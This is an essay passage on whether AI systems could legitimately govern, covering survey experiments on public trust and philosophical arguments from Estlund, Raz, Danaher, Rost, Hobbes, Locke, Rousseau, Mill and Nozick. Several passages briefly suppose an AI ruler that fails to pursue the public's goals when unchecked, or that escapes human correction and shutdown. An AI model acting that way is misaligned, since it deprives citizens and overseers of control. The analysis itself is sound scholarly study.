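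An AI system can also be an agent, since its outputs affect the principal, who usually can't see how it reached them. The theory normally assumes that agents look after their own interests, for instance by slacking. Wuttke and colleagues argue that an AI system can cause the same trouble without having interests, because biased training data or a badly chosen goal can also lead it away from what the principal wanted. A government is also often in a weaker position than the theory assumes, because it has to take the software that a supplier offers and can't dictate terms.

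Principals also face a dilemma between competence and control. They want the most capable agent they can get, but the further its abilities exceed their own, the harder it is to supervise. Wuttke and colleagues divide the resulting problem for AI into three parts:

- **Assessability:** Can officials understand how the system reaches its decisions?
- **Dependency:** Can the government still manage without it?
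- **Contestability:** Can people challenge a decision and get it changed?

A housing office might use AI to cut the wait for a decision from twelve weeks to two. Because residents like the faster service, the council might then extend the system to benefits and school places and stop replacing caseworkers who retire. Five years later, a family could get a baffling refusal and find that no one in the building can explain or overrule it.

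Wuttke and colleagues tested the psychological part of this account on 1,198 people in the UK. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, covering taxes, welfare benefits and the risk of releasing a defendant on bail. Each description presented either human officials, an AI system and its advantages, or an AI system, its advantages and one of the three problems. Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense of having lost control over its decisions on scales from 1 to 7.

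Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the sense of lost control by 0.36 points. When participants also read about dependency, their sense of lost control was 5.43, compared with 4.14 under human officials. Roughly 0.9 points of that 1.3-point difference came from the paragraph about dependency, and the rest from the AI and its benefits. The other two problems had almost the same effect. All three pushed trust in government below its level under human officials, even though participants had also read about the benefits. Depending on the problem, 65.6 to 70.5 per cent of participants wanted the state to use less AI.

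This is good evidence that people care about control as well as service, but the design probably made the effects larger. Participants read about AI systems that were opaque or impossible to challenge, but no group read about human officials with the same faults, even though many people have dealt with such officials. One statement used to measure lost control said that "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect one's life. Someone who has just read that nobody can challenge the AI's decisions will naturally agree, but this may not have a lasting effect on how they feel about the government.

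The experiment also doesn't show that support declines over time, which is the central claim of "failure by success". Wuttke and colleagues gave participants information they expect the public to learn later, and assumed it would have the same effect then. La Boétie would have predicted otherwise, because by the time the public understands how dependent the housing office has become, many residents will never have dealt with a caseworker and may find this dependence no more alarming than dependence on electricity. To find out, researchers would have to question the same residents for years after an office hands over its decisions, and compare them with residents of a similar town that kept its caseworkers.

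### What imaginary governments can't show

Most research on attitudes to AI relies on asking people questions. Of the 251 publications Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, nearly 60 per cent used surveys and another 12.4 per cent used survey experiments. Vignettes, which are short invented scenarios, are useful because researchers can change one detail and measure its effect. But, as with the polls, respondents' answers have no consequences for them.

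Participants in vignette studies are also told things as fact that would be disputed in real life. When Wuttke and colleagues told participants that an AI system was efficient, most of them presumably accepted it. If a real minister said so, the opposition would disagree, a rival company would offer a cheaper product and a trade union would list the system's errors. Support for a real system would depend on whose claims and warnings people believed. A government that wanted approval for its AI would have good reason to advertise the shorter waiting times and not mention the retired caseworkers.

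The work on permits, taxes and benefits is also limited because it concerns the application of rules that elected politicians made, so it provides little evidence about support for letting AI make the rules. Starke and Lünich came closer with the EU budget, but their participants answered in 2019, when few people had ever talked with a capable AI system, and König's answered in 2021. People who now use AI every day may have become more comfortable with it or learned more about its faults, so the levels of support in these studies are probably out of date. The difference in support between AI that assists and AI that decides is more likely to last, because it has appeared in different countries, years and kinds of research.

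These experiments also never told participants that their own party backed the AI system or that an opposing party was against it, even though party loyalty already leads many voters to tolerate candidates who break democratic rules.

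## Whether better judgement gives a right to rule

Many participants in the Global Dialogues thought an AI could decide better than their representatives but didn't want it to decide for them. These views are compatible if a ruler needs more than competence, and philosophers have argued about what else a ruler needs since Plato proposed that philosophers should be kings.

The argument for letting a more competent AI system rule has four premises:

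1. Some political decisions are better than others.
2. An AI system could reliably make better ones than people do.
3. People could know this.
4. Whoever decides better should have political authority.

If all four are true, an AI system that decides better should rule. Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out an older version of the argument, about a small human elite. Many democrats reply that political questions have no true answers, or that everyone knows the answers roughly equally well. The philosopher David Estlund finds both replies inconclusive and instead disputes the last step, that those who know best should rule.

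### Means and ends

Premise 1 is hard to deny. Estlund (2009) points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that if fairness were all that mattered in an election, a country could save money by flipping a coin instead. This would be fair, since everyone would have the same zero chance of changing the result. Almost everyone would reject it, presumably because they expect votes to reflect some thought about what would be better. Viehoff (2016) adds in *Authority and Expertise* that it is hard to make sense of criticising politicians, or choosing between them, if no decision is better than another.

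Premise 2 covers two different abilities, working out how to reach a goal and working out which goals matter most. Suppose a government can spend its €500 million housing budget in two ways. Plan A would house 10,000 families, 500 of them now living in shelters. Plan B would house only 8,000, but 3,000 of them would come from shelters. A good enough AI system could supply these numbers. Which plan is better depends on how much more a shelter family's claim should count than another family's. Plan B is better if it should count more than 1.8 times as much, and plan A is better if it should count less than that.

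By late 2026, AI systems could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Both kinds of work can be tested, proofs with a checking program and software by running it. These successes make it plausible that AI will become very good at predicting what each housing plan would do, although predictions about a society take years to check and people change their behaviour in response to the plan. The successes provide almost no evidence about whether a shelter family should count one and a half times or three times as much as another family. They also don't show that a capable system would pursue the goals the public gave it.

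Claims of superior judgement deserve checking even for a narrow prediction. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes. The court allowed it only to inform sentences and required that judges be warned about its limits. Research published after the court's approval found that COMPAS did no better than untrained volunteers with minimal information. COMPAS is far simpler than current AI, so its failure is weak evidence of what a current system could do.

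Expertise about means can justify some authority. Viehoff imagines a doctor on a plane who directs another passenger in saving someone's life. The passenger ought to do as the doctor says, even if the doctor has no special insight into ethics, because the passenger already has a duty to help. Government orders are rarely conditional on a goal in this way. When a government tells parents to send their children to school, somebody has already decided how much education matters compared with everything else.

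Parliament could weigh the ends itself and leave the rest to the AI system. If parliament decided that a shelter family counts double, for example, the system would choose plan B. But parliament can't foresee every conflict. Next year's plans might differ in how they treat large families, disabled tenants or towns with no jobs, and whenever the law doesn't cover a case, the system has to choose between ends as well as means. A defender of full AI rule therefore needs evidence that the system weighs ends well.

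### Checking a record that nobody can follow

People can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. Viehoff, for example, can't make shoes but can tell whether a pair fits. Citizens might likewise assess an AI system by its results, without trying to follow its reasoning.

This could work quite well for means. The housing system could publish its predictions for each of the forty districts in January, and independent auditors could compare them with what had happened by December. The government could also pick ten districts at random and leave them to human planners. If waiting times fell faster in the other thirty, year after year, people would have good evidence for the system, even if nobody understood how it worked.

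But someone has to choose the measure. Average waiting times might fall because the system closed the files of families who missed a letter. Housing officers would probably notice this, but they might miss a subtler problem. *Cognitive Comparability* describes a regress in which people need good measures to judge the system, but may be unable to tell whether a measure still tracks what they care about without abilities that only the system has.

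Checking a record of judgements about ends is even harder. Viehoff argues that people can assess somebody's past moral judgements only by their own considered moral views. Two voters who agree on every forecast might therefore pick different experts. If a system chose plan A, a voter who thinks shelter families should count triple will regard it as a poor judge, while a voter who thinks all families should count equally will regard it as a good one.

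Viehoff uses this to argue against expert rule without relying on any special right to vote. An expert's authority is supposed to make up for the citizen's mistakes, so it helps only if the citizen can identify the expert more reliably than they can answer the question itself. Suppose someone choosing alone gets 60 per cent of decisions right. One AI system gets 80 per cent right and a rival gets 30, and both are advertised as the best. Someone who picks between them at random would be right 55 per cent of the time, which is worse than deciding alone. They gain only if their chance of picking the better system is above 60 per cent.

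Political authority also has to cover most people in a country. If citizens with different values have reason to follow different experts, no single expert has authority over them all. They could all follow the same system by obeying whichever one the government installed, as small children obey their parents without asking whether their parents are wise. Viehoff thinks this is very unlikely to be worth doing in politics. People would also keep obeying just as readily after the system had gone wrong.

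### Why an expert isn't automatically a boss

Even if people could know that an AI system decides better, they would need a further principle to conclude that it has a right to rule. Estlund's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) compares inferring authority from expertise to saying, "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule." Even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government.

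Estlund's main illustration is religion. Suppose one religion is true and its followers therefore know better than anyone else how people should live. If knowing better were enough to justify rule, they would be entitled to govern people who sincerely and reasonably doubted that the religion was true. Estlund concludes that a claim to expertise can justify authority only if it is acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Some mistaken views qualify, but the objections of racists who want to rule other races don't count.

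The economist Bryan Caplan, who had suggested giving economists more votes, replied in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer to the question of who should be boss than "because there are more of us". He added that Estlund's test looked close to a circular defence of democracy. Estlund had already granted, in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), that a majority also bosses people and needs a justification.

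Estlund bases that justification on an analogy with jury trials. A jailer must not free a convicted prisoner just because he thinks the jury got it wrong. The verdict binds partly because trials tend to reach the truth, but it still binds when a particular jury errs, even if some other method would be more accurate. On this view, democracy needs to do better than a coin toss and better than any other method that all qualified points of view can accept. An AI system that had studied every trial might give the jailer an excellent reason to believe a prisoner was innocent without giving him the right to free the prisoner.

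The philosopher Thomas Mulligan objects that such public-reason arguments would also rule out democracy and every other plausible arrangement. This is a serious problem, because a reasonable person can doubt that voters do better than chance. Estlund's test may also leave some room for AI. It excludes the religious rulers because others can reasonably doubt their expertise. If an AI system's superiority became as hard to doubt as a calculator's, that objection would be much weaker. This might happen for tax forecasts, but it is much less likely for the question of how much a rich person owes a poor one.

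### Guardians, voters and groups

The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by those with superior knowledge "guardianship". The case against it, as *Cognitive Comparability* summarises it, is that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than anyone can be expected to have, and that no identifiable group has shown that it has them. A sufficiently advanced AI might meet the requirement for knowledge. It is less clear what would count as virtue in a machine, but at a minimum the machine would have to pursue the public's good even when nobody could check. Dahl's argument is therefore weaker against AI than against human guardians, but the requirement for virtue still applies.

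Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends epistocracy, argues that many voters are so badly informed that a country may justifiably restrict their participation, since their mistakes fall on everyone else. His argument is strongest when he asks why people should have to live with decisions that others made carelessly. Estlund warns against inferring too much from voters' poor scores in political quizzes, because parents also do badly when pollsters ask them about raising healthy, educated children. Even if voters are incompetent, that counts against the current arrangement but doesn't show that any particular replacement, such as rule by AI, is better.

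The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a group of people who think differently and talk a problem through can outperform individual experts, because its members notice different things. In a meeting about plan B, for example, a bus driver might point out that the new flats are nowhere near a bus route, and a nurse might point out that the shelter's residents need a clinic. A thousand copies of one AI model might not offer this advantage, because they could all overlook the same problem.

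Landemore's argument implies that an AI system would have to decide better than a well-run discussion, including one in which people use AI to find the facts, and not just better than the average voter. This is a claim about who performs best, so evidence could defeat it. *Cognitive Comparability* notes that Landemore's case concerns minds of broadly the same kind and may not extend to a machine with a different kind of ability. Someone who opposes AI rule only because groups are wiser would have to give up that objection if the machine turned out to be wiser than groups.

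### A tax system with a good record

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered the most promising way of connecting competence to authority. On his service conception, authority is justified if following its directives helps people act better on reasons they already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses taxation as an example. People already have reason to contribute a fair share to the common good, and a tax authority helps them do it by setting up an efficient and fair system.

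Suppose an AI system has set a country's tax rates for twenty years. A typical citizen's own estimate of their fair share would be wrong by €900 a year, while the system's figure is wrong by €200, so that citizen does better by paying the system's figure. An economist whose own estimate would be wrong by only €100 probably does too, because public services depend on everyone following the same rules. Raz thought the ability to secure this kind of coordination was a major factor, perhaps the main one, in making political authority legitimate.

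Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, identifies two more conditions. The first is that the authority's directives must come from its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to its subjects. A system that set tax rates to please the company that owned it would fail this condition, even if the rates happened to be fair. The second is that deciding the matter correctly must be more important than deciding it for oneself. Government psychologists might be better at choosing people's friends than the people themselves, but people should still choose their own. Individuals don't have the same claim to set their own tax bills, though a people might have a claim to decide for itself how much tax to raise.

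Twenty good years are also weaker evidence than they look. Suppose poverty fell from 15 to 10 per cent while the system set the rates, but fell from 15 to 11 per cent in similar countries with human finance ministers. The system may have contributed only one of those five percentage points. And if its developer replaced the underlying model last spring, the new model has a record of only a few months.

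In a 2006 article that Kirby quotes, Raz wrote that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". Kirby finds this hard to reconcile with other parts of Raz's work, which allow a government to act on truths about the good that some citizens don't believe. If legitimacy must be knowable, an AI tax system has no authority when nobody can establish its quality, even if it is superb. Otherwise, people could have a duty to obey an AI system with no way to find out that they do.

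Raz's test also can't by itself justify replacing an elected government with AI, because it compares following an authority with acting alone, and an elected parliament could pass it too. If parliament's tax rates were wrong by €400, they would be worse than the machine's but still much better than each citizen's guess. If the right to tax always went to the body that provided the better service, as a defender of AI rule might propose, every small improvement could move it and people would hardly know whom to pay. A settled rule has to determine whose rates are in force, and in a democracy that rule is the law.

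Viehoff distinguishes the view that expertise gives people a duty to obey the expert from the view that it is only a good reason to appoint the expert to an office whose authority comes from somewhere else. On the second view, the twenty-year record is a reason for parliament to keep the system in the job. If parliament unwisely replaced it with a worse system, citizens would still have to pay the rates the new system set. Viehoff doesn't think experts are entitled to such offices, but thinks voters and the designers of institutions may take expertise into account.

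Even if Raz's argument fully succeeded, it wouldn't give an AI system a right to stay in power. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that a client might do better by following a financial adviser's instructions, yet the adviser has no standing to demand that the client obey. Raz answered that his theory was only about the power to impose duties, which is different from a right to rule. Citizens could therefore have a duty to pay the system's taxes and still be free to replace it the following year.

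Critics also doubt that an authority is legitimate just because people do better by obeying it. *The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses Scott Hershovitz's objection that Raz's test can't rule out a rational and expert dictator. In Thomas Christiano's counterexample, an opponent of the Nazis accepts their offer to run a chemical weapons factory because any other manager would be more effective. He best serves his own reasons for slowing them down by following their orders incompetently, but it would be perverse to say that they have legitimate authority over him. Nathan Adams would also require an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that comes with giving orders. It is an open question whether a machine could recognise that responsibility, and setting good tax rates for twenty years wouldn't show that it could.

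### Danaher's threat of algocracy

A good tax record bears mainly on results. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, asks three things of algorithmic power: it must aim at justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and be in the hands of those with the authority to use it. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, concentrates on procedures. Danaher uses "algocracy" broadly, for any system in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do, so the term covers some cases of assistance as well as delegation. The argument is short:

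1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon's warehouses. People used to store books with books and kitchenware with kitchenware. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space, which is more efficient. Workers are still there and know why the system exists, but they can't find anything unless the software plots their route.

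One reply is that a general explanation ought to be enough. People could know that a tax program looks for likely evaders without knowing which details it uses to identify them. Danaher disagrees, because a government that respects people as equals can't coerce them on the basis of factors they have no chance to examine. People don't need to follow every line of code, but they need to know more than the program's purpose.

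Another reply is that engineers could build clearer systems, which Danaher thinks is possible in principle but difficult. Companies and governments have reasons to keep their methods secret, programs that learn from data often can't provide explanations for their results, and each new algorithm usually works on top of many others. It also doesn't help if the programmers hold the real power, because people would then be ruled by an unelected technical elite instead of by algorithms.

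The first premise is more open to attack. Few taxpayers understand the whole tax code, yet few think this makes every tax illegitimate. Danaher could answer that somebody understands each part of it, so an accountant, a journalist or an opposition politician can find an unfair rule and explain it to everyone else. That seems right, but it means that legitimacy doesn't require every citizen to understand the government's decisions, only that enough people outside the government can understand them and that the public has reason to trust those people.

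Danaher also concedes that removing algorithms could make decisions worse and less fair. Tal Zarsky, whose work Danaher discusses, argues that automated decisions can protect minorities from officials' hidden biases, and suggests that some of the unease about automation comes from a majority that benefits from those biases. Programmers can build the same biases into software, but they can also look for and remove them. Danaher therefore treats participation as one value to weigh against others, and doubts that any single remedy, such as human review, would preserve it. The dispute continues in Volkov's *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), which takes Danaher's argument as the leading attempt to justify the intuition that rule by algorithm would be illegitimate.

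### Do theories of government assume comparable minds?

Tony Rost argues in *Cognitive Comparability* that theories of legitimate government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, which would not be true if the ruler were much more intelligent. To test this, Rost imagines a system far more capable than any human institution but with limited authority. A constitution confines it to certain tasks, lower levels of government stay democratic, and people can override it and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job.

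| Condition | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can people make it justify itself and impose consequences? | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is disputed |
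| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its power? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government can't? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it fails? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

Rost separates opacity, where people lack the tools to see how a system reasons, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of its reasoning and still not follow it. Better tools could solve opacity but not incomprehensibility. Rost expects incomprehensibility in this case, because a system whose advantage comes from reasoning that humans can't do would lose that advantage if it had to reason as humans do.

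Some of the safeguards would fail together under a superintelligent system. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to a legislature, so one safeguard makes up for another. But citizens need to be able to evaluate what a superintelligent system does in order to assess its reasons, judge its performance or contest its decisions. If they lose that ability, they lose all three safeguards.

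Rost considers the objection that the result is circular, because the conditions come from democratic theory and the imagined ruler is by definition beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the framework gives varied results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely pass on accountability, while sentencing software partly fails on legitimacy. This shows that the conditions aren't too strict for anything to pass. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because three of the conditions require that people can evaluate the ruler, and they can't evaluate the one Rost imagines. Rost also treats each condition as necessary, while admitting that existing institutions don't fully satisfy all six.

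The claim about comparable minds is partly right. Adults have authority over small children, who can't assess their reasons, and courts appoint guardians for people with severe dementia. Such authority can be legitimate despite the large mental gap. But it depends on oversight by people whose minds are comparable to the parent's or guardian's. Other adults can check on the parent or guardian, and a judge can remove them. No human could oversee a superintelligent ruler in this way. Another AI system might, and Rost suggests that several systems with different goals could check one another, but people would then need some reason to trust the systems doing the checking.

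A gap in intelligence also matters less where checking an answer is easier than finding it. A fairly simple program can verify a proof that no human could have discovered. An AI ruler could be far cleverer than its subjects and still prove to them that its budget added up. But it could offer no such proof that a family in a shelter should count for 1.8 times as much as any other family, and a citizen who thought the figure should be three might not have misunderstood anything.

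## Whether a people may give away its right to govern itself

Citizens could agree to let an AI system decide how much a shelter family's claim should count, even though no system can prove the answer to them. Suppose the voters in the budget referendum understand the law perfectly, nobody has misled or threatened them, and 60 per cent choose version C, which nobody can ever repeal. The majority's consent is real on the day of the vote, but it is less clear that it still binds them ten years later, or that it ever binds the 40 per cent who voted no. Philosophers argued about this long before computers, usually by asking whether people could bind themselves to a king or a slave-owner.

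### Hobbes's permanent sovereign

In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after years of civil war in England, Hobbes gave the classic argument that a people's consent to give up governing itself can be binding. His first premise is that people with no common power over them will fight. To escape this, each person agrees with every other to give up their right of governing themselves to "this man, or to this assembly of men", on condition that the others do the same.

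The subjects make the promise to one another, and the ruler promises nothing. In *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, a later chapter of the book, Hobbes concludes that the ruler can't break the agreement, so the subjects can never withdraw on the grounds that he broke it. Each subject is also "author" of everything the ruler does, so anyone who complains of injury is complaining about himself. People who voted no must obey too, because by joining the assembly they tacitly agreed to accept the majority's choice. If they refuse it, they return to a state of war, in which anyone may destroy them without injustice.

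Hobbes had human rulers in mind, but a machine that couldn't make or keep a promise might still qualify as his sovereign, because the sovereign doesn't make one. It is less clear whether a machine could act on people's behalf. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, Hobbes compares a representative to an actor whose words belong to an author. He says an overseer can represent a bridge or a hospital, but these can't authorise the overseer because they can't be authors. This doesn't exclude an AI ruler, since the citizens would be the authors and the machine only the actor. But Hobbes expects a sovereign to judge for itself what peace requires, so if the system only carried out its developer's instructions, the developer would be the sovereign.

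Even Hobbes would probably reject version C as written. He thinks a sovereign can hand over some powers, such as coining money, but not the power to raise money, because a sovereign without it cannot pay an army. If a sovereign seems to give away an essential power without openly renouncing sovereignty, the grant is void. So a sovereign parliament that gave an AI system permanent control of taxes and spending, and still called itself sovereign, would have given away nothing. To make the transfer binding, it would have to hand over the army and the courts as well.

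Hobbes also argues in *Of the Liberty of Subjects* that people owe obedience only as long as the ruler can protect them, and that nobody can give up the right to defend their own body.

The argument is weakest at its first premise. People who expect a civil war may sensibly accept almost any ruler who can prevent one. But voters in a working democracy are choosing between a budget written by an AI and one written by parliament, and neither is likely to lead to civil war.

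### Locke on what people have to give

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that nobody can give away more power than they have. In his view, people have no right to take their own lives, so they can't give a master the right to kill them whenever he likes, even by consent. They can agree to limited service, which Locke calls drudgery rather than slavery. He notes that in the Bible a master who knocked out a servant's tooth had to set the servant free.

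Later in the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke applies the same reasoning to government. A legislature has only the powers that its people pooled to create it. None of them had arbitrary power over their own life or over anyone else's life or property, so the legislature doesn't have it either.

Locke's argument about one's own life depends on his belief that human beings belong to God, and people who think adults may end their own lives will reject it. His argument about other people needs no religious premise. Whatever rights the 60 per cent have over themselves, they don't own the other 40 per cent. Locke does let a majority consent to taxes on everyone's behalf, because everyone joined the society on those terms. But the right to decide for fellow members doesn't obviously include the right to hand them over to somebody else.

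The argument is about what power people have to give, so it applies to a machine as well as to a king. But it wouldn't rule out an AI system that followed published rules, served the public good and couldn't seize property at will, because that system wouldn't have arbitrary power in Locke's sense. Locke would object more to how the system was given its authority. In his view, the people appoint a legislature "to make laws, and not to make legislators", so parliament could not create version C by itself.

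The referendum avoids that objection because the people themselves voted. But Locke also requires that the majority consent to taxes, directly or through deputies they have chosen. A defender of version C could say that voters gave this consent permanently in the referendum. Locke's comments on permanent rulers suggest that he would be uneasy about this. He worried less about assemblies whose members later go back to living under their own laws than about a single ruler or a permanent assembly, which may come to see its interests as separate from the public's. An AI system would resemble these permanent rulers because it would never go back to being a taxpayer.

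### Rousseau on promising to obey

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued that if one man can sell himself into slavery, a whole people can submit to a king. Rousseau replied in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a slave at least gets subsistence in return, whereas a king lives off his subjects. He added that peace alone doesn't make the bargain worthwhile, because people also live peacefully in dungeons. This part of his argument is weak against a good AI ruler, which might give people far more than it cost to run.

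Rousseau's deeper objection, in *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*, is that "the power indeed may be transmitted, but not the will." He describes sovereignty as the exercise of the general will, which aims at the common good. A people can say that it now wants what a certain man wants, but it can't say that it will also want whatever he wants tomorrow. Rousseau thinks a people that simply promises to obey stops being a people. In the referendum, for example, voters can read and endorse this year's AI budget, but they can only promise to put up with the budget for 2050, because it doesn't exist yet.

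One of Rousseau's supporting claims is less convincing when the ruler is a machine. He says one man's will might always agree with the general will, but only by chance, because individuals favour themselves. Engineers could try to design a system that agreed with the general will and test how well it did. Even if they succeeded, voters still couldn't will a decision they hadn't seen.

Rousseau thought the people could delegate power to officials. In *Of the Social Contract Part 2*, he describes government as a commission that the people can "limit, modify or recover at pleasure". Under such a commission, an AI system could carry out laws that the people have made.

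### Selling oneself

John Stuart Mill thought the law should usually leave adults' voluntary choices alone, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that it shouldn't enforce a contract in which someone sells himself as a slave. He reasoned that the law leaves people alone for the sake of their liberty, which selling oneself ends, and that freedom can't require a person to be "free not to be free". Mill added that a voluntary choice is evidence that an arrangement suits the person who makes it. Once a slave can't choose to leave, his staying is no longer evidence that the arrangement suits him.

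The point about evidence applies well to government. If voters renew an AI system's mandate every four years, each renewal is some sign that it still suits them, whereas thirty years under version C would show only that nobody could repeal it.

But Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery can't extend to every choice that closes off later ones, because that would rule out having children and donating a kidney. Mill also grants that life constantly requires people to accept limits on their freedom. Someone whose government lets an AI set its budget still chooses a job, a home and friends, and is far from being a slave. His argument is therefore much stronger against handing an AI every political power than against handing it one.

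He adds that people should perhaps have some liberty to withdraw from any contract that is not about money. He recognises that withdrawing can wrong those who have built their lives around a promise. An AI system presumably has no life plans that repeal could ruin. Pensioners and hospitals may have planned around its budgets, but they would need notice, and perhaps compensation, rather than a permanent law.

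The American philosopher Robert Nozick disagreed with Mill about voluntary slavery. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked whether a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery and answered, "I believe that it would." This view rests on the idea that people own themselves and may dispose of what they own.

The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) denies that Nozick was defending self-enslavement in a passage where people sell shares in their rights. It reads the passage as an allegory of how state power grows, and argues that slavery would contradict his view of rights as inviolable. The passage may be an allegory, but Nozick's remark about selling oneself comes from a different chapter. According to *Nozick, Self-Ownership, and the Problem of Self-Enslavement*, he later said that he had never been convinced by his position on self-enslavement but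 couldn't see how to avoid it. The paper suggests that he could have avoided it by holding that people own themselves because they continuously create their own lives, and that the value of doing so counts against enslaving anyone, including oneself.

David Ellerman thinks liberals have dismissed Nozick too easily. In 1982, under the name J. Philmore, he published an article that pretended to agree with Nozick. *The Libertarian Case for Slavery (A Spoof on Nozick)* explains that the aim was to show how superficial the usual arguments against self-sale are when the people making them accept "self-rental", or ordinary employment. The challenge is fair because both contracts put one person under another's orders. The obvious difference is that an employee can resign, and the same difference separates delegation from alienation.

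Even if Nozick was right, the 60 per cent could sign away only their own rights, not those of the other 40 per cent, and a national budget can't apply only to the people who signed. His view would justify version C only if everyone agreed to it. Selling rights also requires a buyer, and if the AI system can't own anything, the rights would go to whoever owns the system.

### The kindly master

In *The Tale of the Slave*, Nozick (1974) asks the reader to imagine being the slave of a brutal master. In the second case the master is kinder and beats the slave only for breaking stated rules. In the third he divides things among all his slaves according to need and merit, much as a good housing algorithm would. By the end, the master lets his ten thousand other slaves decide everything by vote, and they count the reader's vote too. Nozick asks at which step the reader stopped being a slave. He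 wanted to unsettle people who think democracy makes the state's power harmless.

The philosopher Philip Pettit understands freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to anyone's uncontrolled power. A slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could start tomorrow. *La Boétie and Republican Liberty* quotes Pettit as saying that people in this position have to keep "a weather eye on the powerful" and try to please them. A state may interfere with people every day without dominating them, provided that it tracks their interests and that constitutional limits on it work. So the master's kindness doesn't free the slave in Nozick's story. A share in controlling the master might, though one vote among ten thousand is a small share and Pettit would want other checks too.

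Consent doesn't remove domination either. Someone who freely sold himself to a kind master would be just as dependent on the master's goodwill as someone born a slave. If version C puts people under uncontrolled power, it would do so even after a unanimous vote.

Pettit describes domination as a relationship between agents, so it isn't obvious who dominates whom when an AI system governs. The system can be the master if it counts as an agent, but if it is only a tool, the master is whoever controls it. A system with no aims of its own, which nobody could alter any longer, would be an awkward case, because people would have to live with its budgets even though no one controlled them. Pettit might say that the voters who installed it had dominated everyone who came after them.

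Saul Newman argues in *La Boétie and Republican Liberty* that Pettit, by concentrating on masters and servants, overlooks people who want a ruler and obey willingly. Pettit also misses the domination that comes from habit, markets and institutions. Following La Boétie, Newman holds that people remain fundamentally free even while they obey a tyrant. He therefore thinks freedom comes mainly from refusing to obey, and less from laws and institutions.

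Newman is right that Pettit's theory can classify a happy servant as dominated but doesn't explain why people submit, or why the servant is happy. Legal safeguards are useful only to people who want to use them. Under version A, for example, parliament may never repeal the AI budget law if voters adore the system. But Newman goes too far in treating people as free because they could refuse. Like the town's unwilling taxpayers, they may not dare to refuse alone. Institutions that let people meet, publish and vote by secret ballot make refusal much less dangerous.

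### Democracies that vote to end themselves

If a majority may decide anything, it may vote to end majority rule, but forbidding that vote would limit what the people can choose. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the same puzzle about parliaments. A parliament with "continuing" power can make any law except one that binds its successors, while a parliament with "self-embracing" power can bind them, but only once. Both ideas are coherent, so logic alone doesn't settle which kind of power a people has.

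The minority's position is a good reason to prefer the continuing kind. Rousseau asks how a hundred people who want a master can have the right to vote on behalf of ten who don't. He answers that majority voting must itself rest on an earlier agreement that everyone accepted. People have good reason to agree to majority rule when those who lose one vote can try to win the next, but much less reason when a single defeat could end the voting.

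In each of the famous historical cases, the people who consented were under pressure or weren't the public at all, so none is a pure example of a public freely giving away its right to govern itself.

In December 1851, the French president, Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, was nearing the end of his term, and the constitution barred him from a second consecutive one. He sent troops to dissolve the National Assembly and arrested leading opponents. The army shot protesters in Paris and crushed risings in the provinces. Less than three weeks after the coup, with more than thirty departments under martial law, he held a plebiscite asking French men to maintain his authority and "delegate" to him the powers needed to draw up a constitution. About 7.4 million voted yes and 640,000 voted no. Women had no vote, and men who voted no had little reason to think it would bring the Assembly back. He may well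 have won a fair vote, since he had taken about three-quarters of the vote in the 1848 presidential election, but the plebiscite can't show that he would have. Although the ballot said "delegate", voters got no practical way to take the powers back. He became emperor a year later and ruled until France's defeat by Prussia in 1870.

The Enabling Act of March 1933 let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. German voters had no vote on the act, which the Reichstag passed by 444 to 94. Police had arrested the Communist members or driven them into hiding, two dozen Social Democrats were missing, and Nazi paramilitaries filled the building. The missing members could not have stopped the act by attending, because 444 was more than two-thirds of all 647 seats. The governing parties held only 340 seats, and the other 104 votes came from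 the Catholic Centre Party and smaller parties, whose members had received both promises and threats. Locke's objection applies directly, since the legislature gave away a power to make laws that the people had only lent it. The act was due to expire after four years, but by then the Nazis had banned every other party, and a Reichstag with no opposition renewed it.

West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 was partly a response to this. Its Article 79 forbids amendments that affect certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the rule that all state authority comes from the people. A council chosen by the state parliaments wrote the document under Allied occupation, the military governors approved it, and ten of the eleven state parliaments ratified it, but there was no referendum. If one simply counts votes, the protection of democracy in Germany therefore has weaker express consent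 than Louis-Napoleon's dictatorship had.

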